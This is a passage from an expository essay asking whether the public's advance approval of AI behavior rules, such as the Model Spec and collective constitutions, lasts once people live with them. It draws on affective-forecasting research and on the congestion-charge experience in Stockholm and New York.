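# Does public approval of AI behavior rules last once people live with them?

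## How people approve AI behavior rules in advance, and what it means for approval to last

An AI behavior rule is a written norm for how an AI system should act towards its users, such as "Do not flatter" or "Decline dangerous requests." Companies that build chatbots publish collections of these rules, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Since 2023, companies and academic researchers have also used surveys and online votes to ask the public what the rules should be. Companies cite agreement in the results to support the rules they adopt.

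Most of that agreement comes from people who have not yet lived with the rule in question. Someone may approve of "do not flatter" on a questionnaire, then miss the praise after three months with a chatbot that never praises their work. Someone else may object to the rule and come to value it. How far surveys can be relied on depends on how often people change their minds this way, which researchers have hardly tested. No published study appears to have asked people to approve a specific rule, assigned those same people to live under it, and then asked them to judge it again. Existing studies each cover only part of this process.

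### From a document to a model's conduct

A written rule affects users only after engineers train a model towards it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Staff write some rules as hard rules, such as refusing to help build a bomb, which neither users nor developers can override. They write others as defaults, such as avoiding flattery, which hold until someone asks for something else. The company then trains its models towards the text and tests them on sample prompts that cover as much of it as possible. ChatGPT still only approximates the Model Spec, because OpenAI usually writes the text up to three months ahead of what its models do, training sometimes accidentally teaches the wrong lesson, and no set of training examples covers everything users will ask. When users seem to change their minds about a rule, they may therefore be reacting to a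 model that failed to follow it.

### A vote that became a constitution

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained what they believed was the first language model to follow rules from a public vote. The project was a joint effort of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group. Its models are long out of date, but it still shows each step from the public vote to a chatbot's replies.

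The team recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add statements for others to vote on. Each person had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. They did less than participants in deliberative polling, who study briefing material and discuss it before they answer.

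Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything that this kind of training could not deliver. ("The AI should report illegal activity" went for that last reason.) That left 275 statements. To choose among them the team used a score that protects minorities. The votes had sorted participants into two clusters, A and B, and the score for a statement *s* multiplies the estimated chance of agreement in each:

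score(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*)

A statement that 95 percent of one cluster liked and only 40 percent of the other would score 0.38. The cut-off was 0.723, roughly the score of a statement that 85 percent of each cluster liked. The team chose that number because it gave the public's constitution 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's existing one, and not for any theoretical reason. Still, the rules that passed had broad advance approval by any ordinary standard.

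The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing replies, the form that Constitutional AI, the training method, requires. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They then trained two models that differed only in whether they used the public's constitution or Anthropic's.

Some of the results would have been hard to guess from the ballot. The public's constitution stressed objectivity. The model that followed it explained at length why the Moon landing was real, while the comparison model refused to answer. It also declined more often than the comparison model to give an opinion on political survey questions. Huang and colleagues think the emphasis on objectivity explains both behaviors. A voter who wanted an "unbiased" chatbot may have had only one of these behaviors in mind, or neither.

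A separate group of hired raters chatted with two models at a time and picked the reply they preferred, making 500 comparisons for each pair. They found the models based on the two constitutions about equally helpful. The model based on Anthropic's constitution had a slight edge on harmlessness, equal to winning about 53 comparisons in 100 and barely statistically significant. The task did not involve the rules behind the replies.

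None of the 1,002 voters had used a model trained on their constitution, since no such model existed when they voted. Some may have encountered similar rules when using Claude, because its constitution and theirs had about half their concepts in common. The researchers report no second vote once the model was ready.

### Fifteen hundred private constitutions

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), collected in November and December 2023, comes closer to getting both halves of the question from the same people. Its participants were 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. Before chatting with any model, each person wrote a short "constitution". They were asked to imagine telling an AI language model how to behave, and to describe the traits it should consistently show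 and any behavior or content they did not want to see.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, later read and coded all 1,500 answers, which averaged 40 words. Truthfulness came up in 49 percent of them, and every other value came up in less than a quarter. People who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the chatbot to give unpopular views. Some people asked for safety guardrails, while others asked for their removal. The percentages are approximate because two human coders working separately agreed only moderately about which values an answer contained (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat the answers as what was at the top of people's minds. That seems right for such short answers in the middle of a survey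 that took a median of 13 minutes, and it is a reason to expect some of them to change.

Participants also used sliders to rate how important various qualities of an AI were to them. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100. Matching the participant's own values averaged 54, with answers spread across the whole scale.

Participants then held conversations, normally six each, on topics they chose. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" before continuing with the best one. Afterwards, participants rated how well that model had done on the qualities from the survey and how much each quality had mattered to their choice. These ratings matched the earlier slider ratings only weakly, so the qualities a person called important in the survey were a poor guide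 to the ones they credited for a choice later in the same study. Kirk and colleagues warn that the conversations, the models or the design of the task could be responsible. The ratings after the conversations also clustered near the top of the scale, which weakens a correlation regardless of what people think.

Most participants (84 percent) had used a language model before, either directly or inside another product. But each participant wrote a constitution and then chatted with models built on other rules, so a low rating in the chats is not evidence for or against the rules that person had written. The original study collected the stated preferences once, though a follow-up came two years later.

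### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) is the largest company exercise of this kind with published results on existing rules. More than 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States. Each person saw between 5 and 20 messages from imaginary users, with four possible replies to each. They ranked the replies by preference and explained their rankings. They also scored a list of criteria for a good reply and could add their own. Participants did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's existing rules for how its models should behave.

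OpenAI had picked messages on matters where people might reasonably disagree. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which presents a dataset from the survey, gives examples: a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, a request from a parent who wants help explaining the family's beliefs about being gay to a child, and one from a manager who wants to avoid hiring women without getting sued. The messages drew on principles from the February 2025 Model Spec, such as "Express uncertainty", "Be empathetic" and "Refuse neutrally and succinctly".

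OpenAI compared people's preferences with its Model Spec, which they had not read, by having one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the document. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

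The 80 percent figure measures how often people's preferences matched one model's reading of the Model Spec, not how many people approve of it. If it counts pairs of replies, as such figures usually do, random guessing would score 50 percent. OpenAI also notes that the ranking model had earlier training on data about human preferences, which probably influenced its reading. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what the model had already learned about people's preferences rather than from the Model Spec.

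OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording, and kept the drafts that raised agreement. Separately, a researcher read the participants' explanations and wrote proposals by hand. OpenAI staff then weighed both sets against safety policy and product plans.

An AI vendor's summary of the announcement, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), quotes one change that OpenAI adopted. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content". The new text allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and adds that the subject doesn't matter, so a speech for or against a particular politician is acceptable. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them. OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that many participants supported. It refused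 to let the models write political content tailored to particular audiences because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale. It had no objection in principle to erotica for consenting adults but put that off until it had better safeguards. A second outside account, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), lists the same decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the September 12, 2025 update to the Model Spec included several improvements based on the survey. OpenAI made several inferences to turn participants' rankings into rules, and it did not show participants the final proposals. It also conceded that people had judged each reply in isolation, for instance supporting erotica without having to consider children's safety.

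Many participants had presumably used ChatGPT, whose models OpenAI trains to follow the Model Spec, but the survey was not designed to connect anyone's answers with their experience of a particular rule. The messages came from imaginary users, and it is easy for a reader to approve of a refusal that someone else receives.

OpenAI did go back to these people, but Hitzig and colleagues were testing whether the criteria participants had written could predict their preferences among new replies. The 685 original participants who returned and 297 newcomers ranked three replies to each message: the earlier favorite, a rewrite that followed the criteria, and a rewrite that aimed only at being helpful and clear. Participants preferred the reply that scored better on the criteria a little over 60 percent of the time. The returning participants saw only messages they had rated before, which makes this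 a useful test of the criteria. But no one had lived under a rule between the two rounds or judged one in the second.

### Three judgments that are easy to confuse

A nurse might agree in a survey that chatbots should decline dangerous requests. This is advance approval, meaning agreement with a rule before experiencing a system that follows it. Some weeks later, she might ask a chatbot about the lethal dose of a drug on her ward, get a refusal, and give the reply a thumbs-down. Her annoyance is an in-use reaction, meaning what people feel, rate or choose while a rule applies to them. If someone asks her about the rule again after six months, she may think it foolish, or she may think it sound and accept the occasional refusal. If she has thought about it, the second answer is later approval and the first is a lack of it.

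In-use reactions are by far the easiest of these to collect, because every chatbot with a rating button collects them. But they are not a reliable substitute for later approval, because the two can conflict. For example, a man who believes, when he thinks about it, that chatbots should not flatter people may still enjoy a chatbot's compliments every day, and his ratings would then count against a rule he supports.

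Huang and colleagues collected advance approval from their voters and reactions during use from different people. Kirk and colleagues collected both from the same people, but those people were reacting to models that followed other rules. OpenAI's rankings resemble advance approval, except that participants judged sample replies and OpenAI inferred the rule. None of the three measured later approval.

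### Why total support can mislead

Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people about a rule in advance, and 800 approve of it while 200 object. All of them then use a system that follows the rule, and some months later the researcher asks them again.

| | Approve later | Object later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in advance | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| Objected in advance | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

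Support has slipped from 80 percent to 76, and a newspaper would probably report that opinion had barely moved. In fact 200 people, a fifth of the group, have changed their minds. The survival rate, the share of those who approved in advance and still approve later, is 680 out of 800, or 85 percent. Among the objectors, 80 out of 200 have come round, which is 40 percent. The totals hide this because the two movements partly cancel:

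later support = (0.80 × 0.85) + (0.20 × 0.40) = 0.76

The same totals are consistent with survival rates anywhere from 70 to 95 percent. If no objectors had switched to support, all 760 later supporters would be original ones, and the rate would be 95 percent. If all 200 objectors had switched, only 560 of the original 800 supporters would remain, and the rate would be 70 percent. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to ask the same people before and after the rule takes effect, rather than poll a fresh sample each time.

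Even then, a survival rate can mislead. Some people change their answers even when nothing has happened to them, so part of the missing 15 percent may be ordinary inconsistency. People who disliked the system enough to leave it may not answer the second question, which would push the rate up. The rule also has to stay the same between the two questions. The OpenAI update that incorporated the survey's results also changed how the models refuse requests, although "Refuse neutrally and succinctly" had been one of the principles behind the survey's messages. OpenAI made further updates in October and December 2025 and in August 2026. Anyone surveying the participants again today would first have to decide which version to ask about.

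There are four main views about what such a table would show for a real rule. Research on affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own feelings, gives reason to think that advance approval is a poor guide to how people will feel about a rule once it applies to them. Research on public reactions to new laws suggests that people who object to a rule come to accept it over time as they live under it. A third view, from research on how preferences form, is that people in these surveys approve a description, and many have no settled opinion of the behavior itself until they experience it. The fourth view is that using AI changes its users, who may then judge the same rule by a different standard.

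## The view that advance approval is a poor forecast of experience

People asked whether a chatbot should point out holes in their arguments usually have to guess what that would be like. Their answer may rest partly on principle, such as a belief that honesty matters more than comfort, but it also rests on a prediction about whether they would be grateful or annoyed. Psychologists who study affective forecasting have found that people get such predictions wrong in some fairly consistent ways. Approval that depends on such a prediction may not last once people experience the rule.

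Daniel Gilbert of Harvard and Timothy Wilson of the University of Virginia did much of the original work. Most earlier researchers had recorded what people expected to feel without checking what they later felt. Wilson and Gilbert's review *Affective Forecasting* (2003) divides a forecast into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotion it will be, how strong it will be and how long it will last. People predict the first part well. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that studies wellbeing, found no notable errors in that part to discuss in its review *Affective forecasting* (2025).

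It is harder to predict how strongly an event will affect one's feelings and for how long. The tendency to overestimate either is called the impact bias. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of car buyers who expect too much lasting pleasure from a new car and might do better to spend the money on something else.

### Breakups, tenure and a lost election

Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, reported six studies with more than a thousand participants. In one, students rated their general happiness from 1 to 7. Those who had never been through a breakup averaged 5.27 and expected to be at 3.89 two months after one. Students who had broken up with someone in the past two months averaged 5.42.

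The researchers found a similar gap among professors. Assistant professors at the University of Texas expected to average 3.42 over the next five years if they were denied tenure and 5.90 if they got it. Former assistant professors who had been denied tenure in the past five years averaged 4.71, while those who had received it averaged 5.24. The group denied tenure had only seven people. Both studies also compared one group's predictions with another group's reports, so, as Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge, the people who had lived through the event may have cared less about it.

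Their study of the 1994 election for governor of Texas avoids that problem, because the same people made the forecast and reported the result. An experimenter questioned 57 voters as they left a polling station, and a colleague reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost, had expected their happiness to fall from 5.00 to 4.07, but they reported 5.33 in the follow-up call. Supporters of the winner, George W. Bush, were about as happy as they had expected to be.

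Across these three studies, the bias was much stronger for bad events (an average effect size of about 0.4, expressed as a correlation) than for good ones (no more than 0.12). Wilson and Gilbert later found clear overestimates for good events too, for example among Democrats before Bill Clinton's re-election in 1996. Still, the early results suggest that people are more likely to overestimate how bad a rule will make them feel than how good.

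### Why people get their feelings wrong

One cause is focalism, the tendency to think about a single event and forget the rest of life. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues tested this in *Focalism* (2000) with 27 football fans at the University of Virginia, about two months before a game against North Carolina. Some of the fans first filled in a "diary" of a coming day, estimating the hours they would spend in class, with friends, at meals and so on. All the fans then predicted how happy they would be after a win and after a loss.

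Virginia won. On a nine-point scale, fans who had not filled in the diary expected to be 1.43 points happier than usual the next day, but were 0.14 points less happy than usual. The diary group expected to be 0.08 points happier than usual and were 0.54 points less happy, a gap too small to be statistically reliable in a group that size. In a larger study, the researchers asked fans on the Mondays and Tuesdays after games what they had been thinking about that day. Three of the 283 answers mentioned Saturday's game.

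People can easily make the same mistake when they answer a survey about AI behavior rules, because it presents one rule and has no questions about the rest of their day. Anyone imagining a chatbot that criticizes their arguments will probably picture the criticism but not their requests for recipes and train times.

Gilbert and colleagues focused on a different cause. When something bad happens, people find excuses, play down its importance and decide they never really wanted what they lost. The researchers call these habits the psychological immune system, and the failure to foresee their effect immune neglect.

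To test for immune neglect, the researchers had 91 female students apply for a small job paying $25. In the unfair version, one business student made the decision using questions that had little relevance to the job. In the fair version, three business students heard answers to questions with an obvious purpose, and could reject an applicant only if all three agreed. The researchers then rejected everyone. In both versions, applicants who had made forecasts had expected to be about two points less happy, on a ten-point scale, ten minutes after the rejection. By then, those in the fair version were 1.26 points less happy, and those in the unfair version were as happy as they had been at the start. The unfair process gave applicants a good excuse for being rejected, but they had not foreseen how much it would help.

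In another of the studies, which is closer to the subject of chatbots, students learned from either a computer program or two experienced clinicians that they had a "mundane" personality. Among students who thought well of themselves, those who imagined hearing this from the computer predicted that their happiness five minutes later would average 3.40 out of 7. Those who did hear it from the computer averaged 5.31. For the clinicians, the average forecast was 4.36 and the average result was 3.80. The groups had between 5 and 13 people each, so the exact figures mean little, but criticism from a machine seems to have bothered people less than expected.

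Focalism and immune neglect usually lead people to overestimate how strongly they will feel. The hot-cold empathy gap, a concept from the economist George Loewenstein, can lead them to underestimate it. People are in a "hot" state when they feel a strong emotion or drive, such as anger or hunger, and in a "cold" state when they don't. In a cold state, they underestimate how much a hot one will change what they want. This may be partly because they can remember having been angry without being able to feel the anger again. The gap also works in reverse, since an angry person finds it hard to imagine being calm.

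Most people are calm when they answer surveys. They may sincerely want an assistant that slows them down and questions them, but not an hour before a deadline. People also tend to overestimate how well they can control their impulses, which may be one reason some who approve of a rule against flattery later choose an assistant that flatters them.

### How large the bias is

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that the usual way of measuring the bias inflates it. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event and then ask, "In general, how happy will you feel?" After the event, they ask people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people take the first question to be about the event. If so, researchers have been comparing predicted feelings about the event with reports of general happiness.

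They tested this on 394 students who preferred a candidate in the 2008 American presidential election. Three weeks beforehand, Barack Obama's supporters predicted almost the same happiness whether they were asked about their feelings in general (7.43 out of 9) or about his victory (7.50). After he won, students who reported their general happiness showed the usual bias, with John McCain's supporters much less unhappy than they had predicted. But among students who reported how they felt about Obama's victory, McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than predicted.

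The correlation between predicted and actual happiness was 0.89 when people were later asked how happy they were about Obama's victory, and 0.30 when they were asked how happy they were in general. The higher figure somewhat overstates people's foresight because it pools both candidates' supporters, and it is easy to predict that McCain supporters will be less pleased by an Obama victory than Obama supporters will.

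Levine and colleagues also asked 99 students how they understood the general question about an election. Depending on the wording of the options, 75 or 81 percent said they took it to be about the election result. In a study of exam grades, adding two questions to clarify the meaning reduced students' overestimate of their disappointment at a low grade by two thirds.

The team then combined 84 earlier studies in a meta-analysis. They measured the bias with Hedges's *g*, which is roughly the gap between forecast and actual feeling divided by the standard deviation (how much people's answers vary). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The overall figure was 0.55, but it varied greatly with how and when researchers asked about actual feelings.

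| Question about actual feelings | Average overestimate (*g*) |
|---|---|
| In general, after a delay | 0.80 |
| In general, immediately | 0.16 |
| About the event, after a delay | 0.37 |
| About the event, immediately | −0.01 |

Only the figure in the top row differed reliably from zero. The studies behind the averages also varied a good deal, and in several of them people underestimated how strongly they would feel.

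Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that the meta-analysis left out many studies that contradicted its conclusion, misclassified studies, merged conditions designed to produce opposite effects, and miscoded some results. With their corrections, the figure for questions about the event rose to 0.53 after a delay and to 0.50 immediately, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies. They also argued that the supposed misreading might be focalism, since people who expect an event to affect them greatly would read any question as being about it.

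Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) answered with new data in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*. One dispute was over whether a couple of filler questions count as a delay. The researchers asked some people to predict how bad they would feel after reading an article about a child's death, and had others read it. The average forecast was 4.92 out of 9. Readers averaged 4.33 immediately afterwards, 3.41 after two questions about how well written and absorbing the article was, and 2.93 after a two-minute video. The forecast was therefore roughly right immediately after reading but about two points too high after the video. A chatbot's rating button, which people press straight after a reply, probably records feelings near their peak.

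On the charge of focalism, Levine and colleagues found that students who considered the election more important were no more likely to misread the question. They also showed that, even with Wilson and Gilbert's changes, the bias remained largest for general questions after a delay. Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood later on, and that focalism is part of the reason. They disagree about how well people predict their feelings about the event itself.

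Later work has mostly tried to separate the parts of a forecast. Lench and colleagues (2019), in *Misestimation of Future Feelings*, found that people's accuracy differed depending on whether they were predicting the intensity of an emotion, how often they would feel it, or their overall mood. In a grant summary on Grantome, Lench and Levine describe early results in which people overestimated how often and how long they would feel an emotion. They predicted its intensity much better, though they tended to underestimate it slightly. *Using emotion to guide decisions* (2023), a paper on forecasts of intensity, also treats people as better at predicting their feelings about an event than their feelings in general.

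This dispute matters for AI rules because a question about approval names the rule, so it resembles "How do you feel about Obama's victory?" more than "How happy are you these days?" Even by Wilson and Gilbert's own figures, the bias on questions that name the event is medium at most. The most dramatic experiments, in which losing an election barely affected people's happiness a month later, are therefore weaker support for this view than they seem.

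But a group's average forecast can be accurate even when its members' individual forecasts are not. Levine and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Mathieu and Gosling (2012), which found a mean correlation of only 0.28 between predicted and actual emotion across 16 studies. The people who expected to mind most were often not the ones who minded most. A survival rate depends on individuals, so it could be low even where the average forecast was right.

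### One rule, two outcomes

Suppose a survey asks about the rule "the assistant challenges weak reasoning." To see what these errors could do, it helps to split each person's view into what they think of the rule's merits and how they feel about living under it:

overall view = merits + feeling

Someone approves if the total is above zero. Real opinions are not this tidy, and the numbers below are invented.

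A shop owner thinks the rule is a good one (+3) but dreads it (−5), so her total is −2 and she objects. Then she starts using an assistant that follows the rule, and it tells her that her plan for a second shop counts the same customers twice. This stings, but she reminds herself that the assistant is only software and has never seen the street, and by the afternoon she is dealing with a broken freezer. After a few weeks the feeling has settled at −1, which brings her total to +2, and she approves.

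Her change of mind fits both immune neglect and focalism, but it may not count entirely in the rule's favor. If she copes by deciding that the assistant's criticisms aren't worth much, the rule bothers her less because it has less effect on her. Not everyone can dismiss the criticisms this way. The students of the 1990s could easily dismiss a computer program, but someone who relies on a current AI model for serious work may trust it in a way closer to how those students trusted the clinicians, whose verdict hurt at least as much as expected.

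A policy analyst also rates the merits at +3 and expects only mild discomfort (−1). His total is +2, so he approves. He imagines the assistant catching a serious mistake in a report before his boss sees it. That happens once, but the assistant also questions loose uses of "therefore" in routine emails a dozen times a day. By the end of the month, his discomfort has grown to −4 and his total has fallen to −1, so he objects.

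The same research can also explain the analyst's case. Gilbert and colleagues argue that people's defenses start working only when an event hurts enough. In their example, nobody needs to rationalize losing a "Best Tied Shoes Award". Each of the assistant's queries may be too trivial to trigger the analyst's defenses. The assistant also keeps reminding him of the rule, so his attention can't drift away from it as a fan's drifts away from Saturday's game. He approved of the rule in a cold state, but many of the queries reach him when he is tired and in a hurry. This explanation is an extrapolation, since none of the six studies in *Immune Neglect* involved a small annoyance repeated over weeks.

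A survey of equal numbers of such shop owners and analysts would find 50 percent support both before and after they lived with the rules, even though none of the original supporters still approved.

People who exaggerate their future feelings about a rule may still approve of it once they live with it, which the simplest version of this view overlooks. If someone likes the rule on its merits (+3) and expects to enjoy the arguments (+4), but the enjoyment fades to +1, their total falls from +7 to +4. They are less enthusiastic but still approve. Overestimating a feeling can reverse someone's view only if the expected feeling outweighed their opinion of the merits, as it did for the shop owner. Supporters like the analyst would turn against the rule only if they had underestimated how unpleasant it would be or changed their minds about its merits.

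### Predicting a feeling and approving a norm

This research applies to AI rules by analogy. Participants predicted how happy or upset they would be, and the researchers did not ask whether they approved of a norm. People's feelings about living with a rule often differ from their approval of it, as with the many drivers who support speed limits that irritate them every day.

It is also unclear how much people are forecasting when they approve a rule in advance. Kirk and colleagues asked people to describe how an AI should behave, and OpenAI asked them to rank replies to imaginary users. Neither exercise required anyone to predict how living with the result would feel. A person who wants chatbots to tell the truth because lying is wrong has made no forecast that could be mistaken. The view is more plausible for rules about tone, flattery and interruption, which mainly affect a user's comfort,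 than for a rule against helping someone build a bomb.

The events also differ, because an election or a job rejection happens once and then fades into the past, while an assistant may apply a rule every day. Many of the participants were American students.

The study of Texas voters came closest to measuring approval. Gilbert and colleagues asked voters about their happiness and also had them rate how good a governor Bush would be, from 1 to 7. Before the election, Richards's supporters gave him 2.93 and expected to give him the same rating a month after a win. A month after he won, they gave him 3.60. He had not yet taken office, so his performance as governor could not explain the change. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that his opponents were making the best of someone they were now stuck with, much as people may rationalize a new law. Bush's rating was still below the middle of the scale,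 and the result comes from only 25 voters. But the voters forecast a judgment as well as a feeling, and those on the losing side did not foresee that they would become more accepting.

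## The view that people come to accept rules they live under

The Texas voters who warmed to George W. Bush had a month to get used to him, but laws last longer. Political scientists have spent decades studying how living under a law changes public support for it, an effect they call policy feedback. If AI behavior rules resemble laws in this respect, surveys taken before the rules take effect will often understate how many people end up approving of them.

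In her review *Policy Makes Politics*, the political scientist Andrea Campbell credits E. E. Schattschneider's 1935 work on American tariff politics with leading researchers to see that policies shape politics as well as result from it. Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) described two main ways this happens. Policies give people resources and incentives, and they give them information and cues about how to see the world.

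Campbell's best-known example is Social Security, the American public pension. It gave older people a steady income and a strong reason to watch Congress, and they became some of the country's most active voters. Suzanne Mettler found a similar effect among Second World War veterans. Those who had studied at government expense under the G.I. Bill were later more active in civic life than comparable veterans who had not used the program.

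These examples are mainly about political participation, but the same forces can change approval. Suppose a woman objects to a new bus lane on her street. She may come to support it because her bus is faster, or because she has arranged her mornings around it and removing it would disrupt them. She may see that the traffic jams she predicted never happened. Or, after a year, the lane may seem a normal part of the street.

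Feedback can also work against a policy. A shopkeeper on the same street may have had no opinion of the lane until his deliveries started arriving late. Political scientists call it self-undermining feedback when the problems people experience under a policy erode support for it. This is especially likely when a policy's drawbacks are obvious and its benefits are not, because benefits that people don't notice can't win many of them over. Mettler found that 60 percent of Americans who had claimed the tax deduction for mortgage interest said they had never used a government social program.

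### Stockholm's trial

The most famous case of growing support is Stockholm's congestion charge. In 2002, the city's Social Democratic mayor promised no tolls before the next election. Her party then needed the Greens' support to govern nationally, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of congestion charges in the capital. Eliasson recounts in *The Stockholm congestion charges* (2014) that opponents called for a referendum because they were confident they would win. Politicians scheduled the vote for September 2006, after the trial.

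The trial ran from January 3 to July 31, 2006. On weekdays, drivers paid the equivalent of one to two euros, depending on the hour, each time they entered or left the inner city, up to six euros a day. Traffic across the boundary soon settled about 22 percent below its 2005 level, and congestion fell by 30 to 50 percent. The authorities then ended the charge and held the referendum, in which a majority voted to keep it. The parties that won the elections held at the same time had opposed the charge but promised to respect the referendum result, and they brought the charge back permanently in August 2007.

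| Date | Stage | Support for the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
| Just before January 2006 | Trial about to start | 34% |
| First half of 2006 | Trial under way | 53% |
| September 2006 | Referendum, with the charge switched off | 53% |
| December 2007 | Permanent charge in force | 65% |
| Late 2013 | Six years into the permanent charge | 72% |

Apart from the referendum result, these figures come from polls and leave out people who answered "don't know". The apparent effect of experience depends on the starting point. By the referendum, support had risen 19 points from its lowest level, but only 10 points from 2004. The 2004 figure is the better comparison for surveys about AI, which usually ask about a rule long before anyone feels its effects. Eliasson describes a common pattern in which people like the general idea of a charge, turn against the detailed plan,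 and come to support it once it is running.

The polls give only total support, so they can't show how many of the original 43 percent still approved later. Asking people to recall their earlier views would not have solved this, because many had apparently forgotten them. In 2006, 29 percent of voters said they had become more positive about the charge that year. In a 2007 survey, only 13 percent said they had become more positive during 2006, although the share planning to vote yes had risen by 19 points.

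### Why opinion changed in Stockholm

Eliasson gives several possible reasons for the rise. The charge may have worked better than people expected, since many had doubted that it would reduce traffic at all, and it may have inconvenienced them less than they had feared. Researchers who compared drivers' accounts of their own habits with traffic counts found that drivers had not noticed about three quarters of the fall in their trips. People may also have got used to the idea of paying for road space, as they already paid for parking, or may have preferred whatever arrangement was in place.

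Press coverage and party politics changed as well. Before the trial, 39 percent of newspaper articles on the subject were negative and 3 percent were positive. By the spring of 2006, 22 percent were negative and 42 percent were positive. After the referendum, the new government earmarked the revenue for a motorway tunnel, and by then every major party had endorsed the charge in some form. Eliasson thinks this helped turn a moral fight over cars into a technical question about traffic.

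Comparing people who paid the charge with people who did not is one way to weigh these explanations. Eliasson divided residents into people without a car, car owners who rarely or never crossed the boundary, occasional payers and frequent payers. Support fell and then recovered in all four groups. Among frequent payers, it rose from a low of 15 percent to 53 percent in 2011. Before the trial, support fell most steeply among people who did not expect to pay anything.

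Frequent payers were always less favorable than others, so self-interest clearly mattered. But it cannot explain why the opinions of people without cars changed in the same pattern. Some may have noticed quieter streets or read about the results, but Eliasson found the pattern among people with different beliefs about whether the charge worked, which suggests that seeing results was only part of the reason.

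He also cites a comparison of Stockholm with Helsinki and Lyon, in which only residents' experience of a charge being introduced could explain Stockholm's higher support. This is good evidence that experience matters, but that experience included the traffic, the press coverage, the referendum and the motorway deal.

Support did not keep growing in Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, which introduced a similar charge in 2013. It rose at first, but *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, a review of the first ten years, found that it later declined, while Stockholm's continued to increase. Gothenburg is smaller and had much less congestion before the charge, so its residents probably had less to gain. The city also raised its peak charge by 22 percent in 2015. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support fell slightly after the systems were revised, so some people who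 had accepted the original charge may not have accepted the new one.

### New York's slower change

New York began charging most cars $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan in January 2025. Six years earlier, before the state had passed the necessary law, 52 percent of New York State residents supported the idea, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Poll* (2019). Governor Kathy Hochul campaigned for the toll in 2023, then halted it in June 2024, weeks before it was due to start at $15. She revived it at the lower price days after Donald Trump won the presidential election, according to Trotter's *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing* (2026).

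The table shows statewide results from Siena College's *Hochul* (2025), which also cites the previous year's polls, and from a later Siena College release (2025).

| Poll | What voters judged | For the toll | Against the toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Hochul's decision to halt it | 23% | 45% |
| December 2024 | Her plan to bring it back | 29% | 51% |
| March 2025 | Whether to keep or eliminate it | 33% | 40% |
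| May 2025 | Whether to keep or eliminate it | 39% | 41% |
| June 2025 | Whether to keep or eliminate it | 37% | 44% |

Support for the toll in New York City rose from 32 percent in December to 42 percent in March, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Siena Poll* (2025), and more city voters wanted to keep the toll than end it in both March and June. Statewide, opponents still outnumbered supporters six months after the launch. Many people outside the city would rarely have paid the toll or seen its effects.

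Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2025) took the May poll as a sign that the toll was steadily becoming more popular, but differences in the questions may explain some of the apparent rise. Voters in December judged a plan, while voters in March chose between keeping an existing toll, as Hochul wanted, and eliminating it, as Trump wanted. In a Morning Consult poll from four weeks after the launch, 59 percent of voters thought Trump should let the toll continue, according to *Six in 10 Voters Say Trump Should Keep Congestion Pricing* (2025), published by the business group Partnership for New York City. A month later, Siena College found only 33 percent of the state's voters in favor of keeping it. The two polls may have covered different areas, so the wording is only one possible reason for the gap.

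Better evidence comes from Yang (2025), in *Essays in the Economics of Transportation*, who surveyed a panel of people in and around the city before and after the toll began. Support rose from 38 to 41 percent within a month, and opposition fell by 8 points, so on balance more people moved from opposition to neutrality than to support.

Yang also found that the share of people who could state the price correctly rose from 35 to 53 percent, and the share unfamiliar with the toll fell by more than half. Only 20 percent had expected to drive once the toll began, but 33 percent did.

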